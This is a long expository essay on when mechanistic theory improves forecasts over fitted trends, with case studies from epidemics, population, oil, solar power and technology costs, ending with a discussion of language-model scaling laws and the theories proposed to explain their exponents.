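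No one knows the true equation for salmon numbers, but Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that George Sugihara's team predicted the 2014 run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than forecasters using any other method. The team used empirical dynamic modelling, which assumes nothing about salmon biology. They found that including sea surface temperature improved the predictions, even though it has no simple correlation with salmon numbers. One year's run is thin evidence, particularly when the method's inventors report the result. Still, it shows that a forecaster can benefit from knowing which variable matters without knowing the equation that connects it to the outcome.

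*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* defends equations on other grounds. A forecaster can generate artificial data from a fitted equation and check whether they look like the real data. In the logistic-map case, this would probably have exposed the bad fit, because a chaotic population follows a rule from one reading to the next, whereas a stable population with large measurement errors produces readings that are mostly noise. If the equation passes this check, the forecaster can use more artificial data to estimate how wrong the forecasts are likely to be.

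The paper adds that model-free forecasts have unknown reliability. This seems too strong, because a hindcast can measure the errors of any method, with or without an equation, as far ahead as the series is long enough to test.

### Roughly right mechanisms in epidemics

Most forecasters who use a mechanism have one that is only roughly right. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tested 14 models under those conditions in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. Their data came from Covasim, which simulates how a disease spreads from person to person, here in a population of one million. They halved, kept or doubled each of four features of the disease, such as the share of symptomatic cases that become severe, and combined these settings with four patterns of movement to produce 324 outbreaks. Every 20 days, each model forecast how many people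 would be in hospital 7 and 14 days later.

The seven mechanistic models divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infectious, hospitalised and recovered, and set the rates at which people move between them. New infections depend on how many people are infectious and how many are still susceptible, so an outbreak slows as fewer people are left to infect. Covasim works the same way but gives each person specific contacts, while the equation-based models assume that everyone mixes evenly.

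No type of model was consistently the most accurate, and each of the 14 models was the most accurate at some point and the least accurate at another. After the researchers dropped each model's worst 5% of forecasts, a plain exponential fitted to the hospital numbers had the lowest average error, at 17% for one week ahead and 39% for two. The best mechanistic model, which also used data on people's movements, had errors of 21% and 41%. An epidemic's growth rate often changes little in two weeks, which helps explain the exponential's success. But the exponential's stated ranges were often far too wide, and it ranked near the bottom on a score that took them into account.

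Mechanistic models did improve relative to other models as the forecasts got longer. Autoregressive models, which predict each day from the days before it, lost accuracy fastest. The error of ARIMA, a standard autoregressive model, rose from 32% at one week to 135% at two weeks. The error less than doubled for five of the seven mechanistic models.

This is the reverse of the chaotic population, where the mechanism helped only for the first few steps because chaos magnifies any error in the starting point. An epidemic model's mechanism limits how many infections it can forecast, because an outbreak can't infect more people than there are. Whether a mechanism helps more or less as forecasts look further ahead seems to depend on which of these effects is stronger, although two weeks is too short to show much about long forecasts.

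Béchade and colleagues also tested how much knowing a parameter helps. They ran four versions of one mechanistic model, with recovery times either fixed in advance or estimated from the outbreak. The fixed values were Covasim's standard averages, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones. The table gives the average errors, including those on real COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020.

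| Recovery times fixed in advance | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | 50% | 27% | 48% |
| Ordinary cases only | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| Severe cases only | 24% | 47% | 25% | 53% |
| Neither | 33% | 54% | 21% | 48% |

Béchade and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not appear to depend on how much the forecaster knew about the disease. But in their simulations, fixing the recovery time for severe cases always lowered the error, while fixing it for ordinary cases always raised it. The likely reason is that they halved and doubled the recovery time for people without symptoms, among other features, but didn't vary it for severe cases. The 8-day figure was therefore wrong for people without symptoms in two-thirds of the outbreaks.

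On the real data, fixing that same 18-day figure made the forecasts worse in every comparison, presumably because it didn't match real hospital stays. Some of the differences are small, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the bacteria result, where a separately measured yield helped because it was accurate for that flask.

### Was it the mechanism that helped?

*Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* (Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for mechanistic models on real data. It compared retrospective forecasts of monthly US cases from 2006 to 2020, made one to six months ahead. Three mechanistic models beat both ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA, partly because the statistical models' forecast ranges were too wide. The mechanistic models' point forecasts were also consistently more accurate than ARIMA's.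 The mechanistic models' lead stayed about the same from one month ahead to six.

The improvement is hard to credit to a correct mechanism. The three models explain the seasonal pattern in cases differently. In one, people's contacts vary over the year. In another, contacts are constant but a carrier's chance of falling ill varies. The third includes no seasonal variation. They can't all be right, yet their point forecasts were almost equally accurate. All three also used a statistical filter that adjusted the model each month as new case counts came in, which may account for some of the improvement. A fairer test would give the same filter to a model with no theory of how the disease spreads.

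*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) proposes a comparison of this kind. Stańczak and Niazi use "virtual cell" to mean a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, usually by predicting the activity of its genes. Many virtual cells are neural networks, and in several comparisons large ones failed to beat very simple predictions, such as no change. Some researchers hope to improve them by building in biological rules, which are equations whose variables stand for named molecules and whose form the modeller fixes before fitting. Stańczak and Niazi found no study that properly isolated what such rules add.

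Their measure, mechanistic predictive gain, starts by putting each model's error on a common scale:

S = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than a trivial baseline, such as predicting no change, and 1 if it reaches the lowest achievable error, an estimate of the error that experimental noise would leave even with a perfect model. The gain is the score of the model with built-in biological rules minus the score of the best comparable model without them. Suppose the baseline error is 1.0 and the lowest achievable error is 0.4. If the model with the rules has an error of 0.55 and the other has 0.64, they score 0.75 and 0.60, and the gain is 0.15. Stańczak and Niazi would require a gain of at least 0.25 in the experiment they propose.

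The choice of rival matters more than the formula. They specify four, each of which tests a different explanation for an improvement:

- An ordinary neural network has the same number of adjustable parameters. If it does as well, the improvement came from the model's flexibility.
- Another rival has equations of the same mathematical type but learns their structure from the data. If it does as well, equations that describe change over time are useful, but the known biology adds nothing.
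- In a third, the biological equations have their connections scrambled. If this does as well, it doesn't matter which molecule affects which.
- The last runs the biological equations separately and passes their output to an ordinary learning program. If it does as well, the biology may be informative, but there is no need to build it into the model.

The researchers would pick the strongest rival before opening the test data, and the model with the rules would also have to clearly outperform all four rivals. The models must be matched in size because at most 16 of the planned model's 6,365 adjustable parameters describe biology. Simply adding the rules to an existing network and reporting a lower error would not show that the rules caused the improvement.

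The proposal also addresses the problem that Perretti and colleagues ran into. Stańczak and Niazi distinguish parameters that perfect observations would determine from those that the actual measurements can determine. They would estimate a biological parameter freely only if early experiments narrow it to within a factor of about 2.7 and it passes two further checks. Otherwise, they would fix it from an independent measurement, restrict it more tightly or combine it with others. If a model predicts well but its parameters remain imprecise or biologically impossible, they would accept the prediction but stop interpreting the parameters biologically.

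Nobody has run the experiment yet. It would use the unfolded protein response, a cell's reaction to a build-up of misfolded proteins. Stańczak and Niazi chose it as a favourable case because biologists already know its main connections, can measure the molecules involved, and know what the test drugs do to it. If the rules don't improve predictions there, that would be strong evidence against them for this kind of task, but a success wouldn't show that they help in systems whose mechanisms are less well known.

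## Which famous extrapolations failed, and why?

Two-week epidemic forecasts and simulated animal populations are a limited guide to forecasts that run for decades, but a few famous long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. Some did well for twenty or thirty years before they failed. The causes were a ceiling set too low, a feedback the equation left out, a change in conditions, or a sensible mechanism with bad inputs.

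### A ceiling for the American population

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give its final form, where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780:

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · e^(−0.0313x))

The forecast therefore capped the population at 197.27 million. The table compares the forecast with the census counts in *U.S. Population Data*. The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which together had fewer than two million people in 2000.

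| Year | Forecast (millions) | Census (millions) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +2% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | 0% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +4% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −2% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |

The forecast was still within 2% of the actual population forty years after the last census used in the fit. The baby boom then pushed the population above the curve, and by 1970 it had passed the predicted ceiling. A logistic refitted to all the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

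Pearl and Reed had a theory of why growth should slow, but they had no separate measurement of how many people the country could support. Their population ceiling came entirely from the slight bend in the data. It was 2.1 times the 1910 population, close to the factor of two that Sandberg and colleagues found typical of early fits.

Adding newer data made the forecasts worse for a while. The 1940 count was below the curve, so Pearl and colleagues fitted a second logistic to all the censuses so far, and its ceiling was only 184 million. The new curve gave 143.8 million for 1950, which was further from the actual count than the old curve's figure. The Depression had lowered the birth rate, and including that temporary slowdown in the fit lowered the ceiling.

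Pearl and colleagues also held that a population would stay on its curve only if nothing seriously altered the conditions of growth, including economic and social ones. This qualification is reasonable, but it could also excuse a failed forecast. In 1940 they could not tell whether those conditions had seriously changed, and wrote that they would have to wait for the 1950 census to find out.

### Oil, with a ceiling from geology

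M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, had what Pearl and Reed lacked, which was outside evidence about the ceiling. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from the fact that oil production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P(t) is yearly production, the area under its curve is all the oil that anyone will ever extract:

Q = ∫ P(t) dt

Hubbert used geologists' estimates to put the total oil the United States would ever produce at 150 billion barrels, of which producers had already extracted 52.5 billion. He then drew a curve by hand that followed past production and had an area under it equal to that total. Because production was still rising, the curve had to peak soon, at about 1965, to stay within the total. In case his estimate was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels, which peaked at about 1970. The extra 50 billion barrels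 equalled about 20 years of production at the 1955 rate but delayed the peak by only about five years.

US production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. This is one of the best-known successes in forecasting, though Hubbert was slightly less accurate than that reputation suggests. The right date came from his higher estimate of total recoverable oil, and IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* points out that actual production at the peak was nearly 20% above his prediction. The peak date depends so weakly on the total that he could get the date about right with a total that was much too low.

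Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas from shale. By 2016, the United States was producing nearly nine million barrels of oil a day, nine times what Hubbert had predicted for this century (Priest, *Ignoring the Shale Revolution*, 2016). Production reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). Total US production is now well over 200 billion barrels. Hubbert also expected natural gas production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970, but EIA reports 39 trillion for 2025.

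Hubbert was right that the amount of oil in the ground is finite, but his reserve figures counted only the oil that producers could extract with the techniques of the day, about a third of the total. He acknowledged this and correctly argued that better recovery in the next 10 or 15 years would hardly move the peak. The forecast failed when he and his readers used the same ceiling to forecast decades further ahead. Unlike the yield of Monod's bacteria, the yield from an oilfield depends on prices and technology, which both changed over that time.

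### World population reaches infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois proposed that human population growth does the opposite of levelling off. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at overcoming natural hazards, and should grow faster per head. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the growth law as

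dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

with a fitted k of about 1. Doubling the population therefore roughly doubles its percentage growth rate, which produces a hyperbola. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, the solution was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical miss was about 7% over nearly two thousand years. At 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the population becomes infinite. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. He was arguing for population control, and the infinity showed that something had to change. All the same, he and his colleagues took the fit seriously enough to attach an error of five and a half years to the date.

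The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Here are the equation's values beside modern estimates, in billions:

| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than three decades, world population was higher than the equation predicted. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist, lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had been falling ever since, while the equation required it to reach 3.7% by 2000. The failed assumption was therefore visible in the growth rate about thirty years before it was visible in the total population.

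Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the loop broke at that slowdown. More people had meant more technology, which had allowed still more people, until growing wealth and knowledge stopped leading to larger families. *End of the world in 2026?* instead says the model needed a limit on resources, as in Verhulst's logistic. That would have prevented the infinity, but probably for the wrong reason, because birth rates fell furthest in countries that were getting richer and better fed.

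Demographers use a method with much less room for surprises. They divide the population by age and sex and move everyone forward a year at a time:

- The number of people aged 41 next year is the number aged 40 now, multiplied by their chance of surviving the year, plus or minus migration.
- The number of births is the number of women at each age, multiplied by the birth rate at that age, added up over all ages.

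A forecaster in 1960 could estimate the number of people over 40 in 2000 by starting from people already born. This method cannot give an infinite population unless someone assumes infinite birth rates. A United Nations projection from the late 1950s used it and gave about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within a few per cent of the actual figure.

Population accounting still depends on guesses about future birth rates. American demographers used this method in the 1930s and 1940s. Its equations were close to exact, but the demographers assumed that the low birth rates of the Depression would last, so they missed the baby boom, as Pearl did.

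### A bell curve for COVID-19 deaths

In March 2020 hospitals needed to know when COVID-19 would peak. Most available models were mechanistic, like those Béchade and colleagues later tested. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, objected to their usual assumption that people would go on mixing as before. Under that assumption, 25% to 90% of the population could catch the disease and millions could die. But in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began, deaths had peaked early under lockdown.

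IHME therefore fitted a curve to deaths directly. Its team's own paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), gives the equation for cumulative deaths per head:

D(t) = (p/2) · [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final total, β is the date when daily deaths peak, and α sets the speed. The error function, erf, is the S-shaped curve you get by adding up the area under a bell curve. The team chose it because other S-shaped curves fitted less well. It estimated how social distancing affects the timing of the peak using places where deaths had already peaked. At first, Wuhan was the only such place, according to Findl and Suárez (2021) in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*.

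This choice settles what happens after the peak. Daily deaths are the slope of D, which is a bell curve proportional to e^(−α²(t−β)²), and their growth rate is

growth rate = −2α²(t − β)

The curve's growth rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the peak and then continuing to fall at the same pace. If deaths rise at 15% a day ten days before the peak, they must fall at 15% a day ten days after it, and at 30% a day ten days after that. An ordinary transmission model doesn't require this pattern. If contact rates stay constant, deaths in that model eventually fall by a steady percentage each day. In Spain and several other places, actual daily deaths stayed near their peak for some time and then declined slowly.

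IHME first forecast 81,114 American deaths over four months, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020). The team's paper, posted on 26 April, lowered the forecast to 60,308 deaths by the end of July, with a 95% range of 34,063 to 140,381. The country passed 60,000 deaths within days. By 31 July the toll was 153,882, above the top of the range, according to Reuters' *U.S. coronavirus deaths rise by 1,453, biggest increase since May 27* (2020).

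The April forecast already included a fix for the symmetry problem. In places with enough data, the team had replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves, with peaks two days apart. Findl and Suárez credit this change with a large improvement, and the sum did follow deaths better into early May. It could flatten the top of the curve, but it could not produce a decline lasting months because each of the 13 curves still fell ever faster.

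The forecast also assumed that distancing measures would stay in place throughout the epidemic, but many states lifted them. Lifting them explains some of the later deaths but not the forecast's errors in the first week. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared next-day forecasts with each state's actual deaths. Each day from 30 March to 2 April, deaths fell outside the forecast's 95% range in between 51% and 76% of states, when this should have happened in only 5%. Updates in April widened the ranges enough to include the deaths in most states, but the central forecasts did not become more accurate.

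On 4 May, IHME (2020) announced a hybrid of the curve and a transmission model, which used data on people's movements, testing and temperature. It forecast 134,475 deaths by 4 August, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. The central forecast was still too low, about 13% below even the 31 July total, but the range included the outcome.

The mechanism may not explain all of this improvement, because the inputs changed too: the new forecast also allowed for 31 states easing their restrictions by 11 May. Marchant and colleagues found that the hybrid initially overpredicted next-day deaths. In its first one-day test, for 3 May or earlier, only 45% of states had death counts within its predicted ranges. A later IHME version built more fully on transmission did better. In *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, IHME reports that its June forecasts were off by 20.2% ten weeks ahead, compared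 with an average of 32.6% across forecasting groups.

Other mechanistic models were wrong in the opposite direction. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely used transmission model for the Austin area in Texas tended to predict too many hospital patients, especially in longer-range forecasts and while cases were surging.

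And a different curve fit did well on the very problem that defeated IHME's. Fokas, Dikaios and Yortsos (2023), in *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model*, used the form

D(t) = F / (1 + b(1 + ct)^(−g))

where F is the final total and b, c and g are fitted. The approach to F follows a power of time, so it is much slower than in a logistic. A version that joins two such curves at the peak, fitted to Italian deaths up to 1 May 2020, matched the count until September, while a logistic fitted to the same data fell short. Fokas and colleagues were testing their own formula on a wave that was already over, which makes the result less impressive. Their explanation is a feedback: people relax as an epidemic wanes, which keeps it going for longer. They showed that a transmission model produces the same slow tail once its contact rates respond in this way.

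Both approaches left out changes in behaviour. The early transmission models didn't include people becoming more careful, and the bell curve didn't account for the effect of people later dropping those precautions.

### Solar power outgrows a detailed model

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. They come from a large simulation of fuel prices, technology costs, demand and government policy rather than a single equation. In the central scenarios of edition after edition in the 2010s, annual solar installations stayed close to their latest level, so total capacity rose in roughly a straight line.

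The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and more than 400 in 2023. A forecaster who expected installations to hold at their 2010 level would have been too low by a factor of about 25. Installations had grown from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000, and a forecaster who extended that exponential growth to 2023 would have predicted more than 3,000, seven or eight times too high. The exponential forecast was closer than the flat one in relative terms, but it was still poor.

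Costs were much easier to extrapolate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, which would cut the cost by about a quarter over the decade, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, a total drop of four-fifths.

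The IEA has always described its outlooks as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the central one included only policies that governments had adopted or announced. This is a fair defence of the agency but not much help to anyone who used the numbers to plan. The simulation correctly made installations depend on costs and policies, but its inputs were costs that fell too slowly and policies that did not change. In reality, cheaper panels led to more installations, which made panels cheaper still, and falling prices led governments to adopt more ambitious policies.

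### How often do plain trends work?

We can't estimate a failure rate from five famous cases. People remember a forecast because it failed spectacularly or because it did well at first. For example, few would discuss Hubbert's forecast if American oil production had peaked in 1960. People don't write retrospectives about dull trends that simply continued. A fair test has to take a whole collection of series and score every forecast.

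Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik did this for technology in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They gathered cost and production data on 62 technologies and ran hindcasts with six proposed laws. The two best known are

- Moore's law in its general form: cost = B · e^(−mt), so that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.
- Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w), where x is everything produced so far, so that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

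Wright's law has a causal explanation, that producers learn by making things, whereas Moore's law relates cost only to time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind because production itself usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Only a technology whose production suddenly speeds up or slows down can show which law forecasts better. A forecaster who expects such a change has a reason to prefer Wright's law, although the hindcasts contain little evidence either way.

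Nagy and colleagues measured errors in logarithms and found that the square root of the error grew steadily with distance, by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), explained where such errors come from. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, if the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

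K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it becomes the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the data. Suppose costs have fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with shocks of about 10%. The trend then predicts that costs will fall by a factor of 2.7 over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so anything from 1.8 to 4 would be unsurprising. At 20 years, the typical error is a factor of 1.9. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes the real ranges wider.

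Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors for technologies as different as chemicals and electronics followed roughly the same distribution after adjusting for each technology's volatility. A simple trend can therefore come with a tested error range, which von Foerster's and IHME's curves never had. But these collections of technologies are also selected, because people keep long cost records for products that survive, and Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement. Their ranges apply to technologies that are already improving steadily, and a forecaster still has to judge whether the next technology is one of them.

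## Does theory tell us how training loss will fall with more computing power?

A language model's loss, or prediction error, follows a power law, much as a technology's cost does under Wright's law. Loss falls by a roughly steady percentage each time developers multiply the model's size, its training text or its computing power by the same factor. Developers fit these scaling laws to small, cheap training runs and use them to plan runs that cost too much to repeat. The laws began as curve fits, and most of the theories that explain them came later.

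### Two fitted laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. AI researchers usually call them parameters, but here that word means the numbers in a fitted equation. Write N for the number of weights, D for the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and C for the computing power, which is about 6ND arithmetic operations. The loss L followed three laws:

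- L = (N₀/N)^0.076, when only the model's size holds it back
- L = (D₀/D)^0.095, when only the amount of text holds it back
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050, when developers divide a given amount of computing power between size and text in the best way

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%. A pure power law eventually takes the loss toward zero, where the model would predict every word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no flattening in their data and left it out of their equations.

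"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is computing power. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

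Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a different equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word comes after "she ordered a". The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The division into three sources of error comes from statistical theory, but the values of all five parameters come from fitting.

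To find the best model for a given C, a forecaster minimises the last two terms while holding 6ND equal to C. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published constants,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

those exponents are 0.45 and 0.15. Ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about 90 times the computing power. Two other methods of analysis gave 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth of the best model size, so model and text should grow at about the same rate.

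With these constants, Gopher's loss should be 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from limited text and only 0.05 from limited size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computing power as Gopher but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. The equation gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. One of the three analyses had used no run above 3 × 10²¹ operations, so Chinchilla tested that analysis at nearly 200 times the computing power of its largest run. The result is good evidence for the new way of dividing computing power between size and text, but much weaker evidence about the floor, because the floor is the same for both models.

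### Why did the laws disagree?

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 predict model sizes that move further apart as computing power grows. With a thousand times more computing power, the best model is 155 times larger if the exponent is 0.73 and 32 times larger if it is 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of fixed length for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made short runs look worse than they were.

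This explanation has not held up well. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then got excellent agreement with the newer one by making three other corrections: counting the computation in the network's last layer, changing the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the training settings to each model's size. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

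Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a cause of the disagreement in how weights were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. This choice hardly changes the count for a large model but greatly changes it for a small one. One of Kaplan's smaller networks, with two layers each 128 numbers wide, had about 0.4 million weights outside the embeddings and 6.4 million in them. A network with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide, had 1.5 billion outside and only 80 million in them. The second network is therefore 3,750 times as large as the first if embeddings are left out, but 228 times as large if they are included. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to the Chinchilla law for small models, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

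These explanations all concern how researchers counted and trained. Kaplan's curves fitted their data very well, so researchers could not tell from the fit that the advice would be wrong for larger models.

The newer law also had problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed the Chinchilla data from the published plots. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, and that rounding the constants biased the law's predictions. The published error ranges were also far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The re-fit has exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for text, which makes the third analysis consistent with the other two. It also raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

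### How much does a floor change the forecast?

If the amount of text is unlimited, the third term disappears, and the published constants give a loss of 2.46 for a model with 10⁸ weights and 2.04 for one with 10⁹. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.081 passes through the same two points.

| Weights | With a floor of 1.69 | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 10⁹ | 2.04 | 2.04 |
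| 10¹⁰ | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.76 | 1.41 |
| 10¹² | 1.72 | 1.17 |

Between the two data points the curves never differ by more than about 1.4%, and the exponent of 0.081 is close to Kaplan's 0.076. Someone with data from models of this size could therefore easily mistake a curve with a floor for one without. At 10¹² weights, a loss of 1.17 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 31%, and a loss of 1.72 means 18%.

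The belief that text is partly unpredictable is a very safe mechanistic prior. It rules out the right-hand column in the long run but doesn't determine where the floor is. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor, E, from the slight bend in their data, as Pearl and Reed did for the ceiling on the American population. The re-fit changed that estimate by 0.13 using essentially the same data. Under the original law, increasing a model from 10¹⁰ weights to infinitely many would reduce loss by 0.16, only slightly more than that change. The estimate is also meaningful only in its own setting, because loss per token depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

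Better fitting methods don't remove this uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for versions of the Chinchilla equation that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these versions to 300 times the largest run's computing power. The versions' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had missed the best fit, in one case by a wide margin. But in an example with artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. All of these fits used the same functional form, so these factors don't include uncertainty about the form itself.

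### Where could the exponents come from?

A theory that gave α, β or E independently of the training runs would help, as Monod's measured yield helped with bacteria. Several theories give an exponent.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the number of independent ways in which the data vary, d. They treat the network as learning a smooth function over a d-dimensional space:

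1. A network with N weights can divide the space into about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. If it fits a straight line within each region, its error there is proportional to the width squared.
3. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

"A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold" predicts that loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 4 divided by the dimension of the data. It confirmed this formula on artificial tasks whose dimension could be varied. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would require text to have about 53 dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.34 would require about 12. Kaplan's fit lets loss fall toward zero, while Chinchilla's includes a floor above zero. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the curve has a floor before comparing the theory with the data.

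Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended this account in 2021 by separating different regimes. If a model of fixed size has plenty of data, its remaining error comes from which examples it happened to see, and its loss approaches a limit in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. The theory predicts this exponent of 1 for any task, without information about the data. An exponent well below 1 belongs to the other regime, where the network is still resolving finer detail and the exponent depends on the structure of the data. Language models have exponents between about 0.08 and 0.37, so they fall in this second regime, where predicting the exponent requires measuring some property of the text.

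Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^(−α). If n grows in proportion to model size N, the size exponent is α. If data are the limit, a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the training text to be learned, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the amount of text, and the data exponent is α/(1+α).

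Nobody had a list of skills and their frequencies beforehand, so researchers choose α afterwards to match the measured results. But a forecaster can check the predicted relation between the exponents for model size and data. Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value is 0.28. The re-fit's 0.35 implies 0.26, but its data exponent is 0.37. Kaplan's 0.076 implies 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. The theory's data exponent is too low in all three cases, and much too low for the re-fit.

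*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) presents a newer theory based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a space of m dimensions, two random directions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average. If this interference causes the loss, doubling the network's width m should halve the loss above the floor, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. A fit to published language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

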